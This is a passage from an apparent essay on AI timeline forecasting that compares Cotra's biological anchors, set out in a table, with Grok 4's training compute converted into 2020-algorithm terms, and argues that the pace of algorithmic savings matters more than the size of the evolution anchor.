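These training runs don't test the evolution anchor. Cotra stated her anchors in terms of 2020 algorithms, so compute used in later runs has to be converted before it can be compared with them. Assuming algorithmic efficiency tripled each year for five years, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP is equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is above her central figure for the lifetime anchor but well below those for the other anchors.

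| Anchor | Cotra's central figure (FLOP) | Weight | Compared with Grok 4, in 2020 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | Passed |
| Neural network, short tasks | 10^32 | 15% | About 800 times larger |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | About 8,000 times larger |
| Neural network, medium tasks | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | About 250,000 times larger |
| Neural network, long tasks | 10^37 | 20% | About 80 million times larger |
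| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | About 800 billion times larger |

The neural network anchors estimate the compute needed to train a network with the brain's processing power, and they differ in how long a task must run before its result is useful for training. The genome anchor is similar, but its network has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes. The remaining 10% of the weight covers the possibility that all the anchors are too low.

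If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, it would reach about 2 × 10^34 FLOP in 2030, close to the anchor for medium tasks. If human-level AI arrives around then, developers will have needed less than a millionth of the evolution anchor, even in 2020 terms. Their success would not show whether 10^41 FLOP of blind search would have worked.

Cotra's error shows that the rate at which people find savings can matter more than the size of the anchor. The dispute over the simulated environment amounts to six orders of magnitude, which would add about 11 years at the growth rate she expected but only six at the actual rate. The evolution anchor leaves out the savings she underestimated. It would become relevant to forecasts again if those savings stopped and larger training runs no longer produced better models, but developers would then need another way to make blind search feasible.
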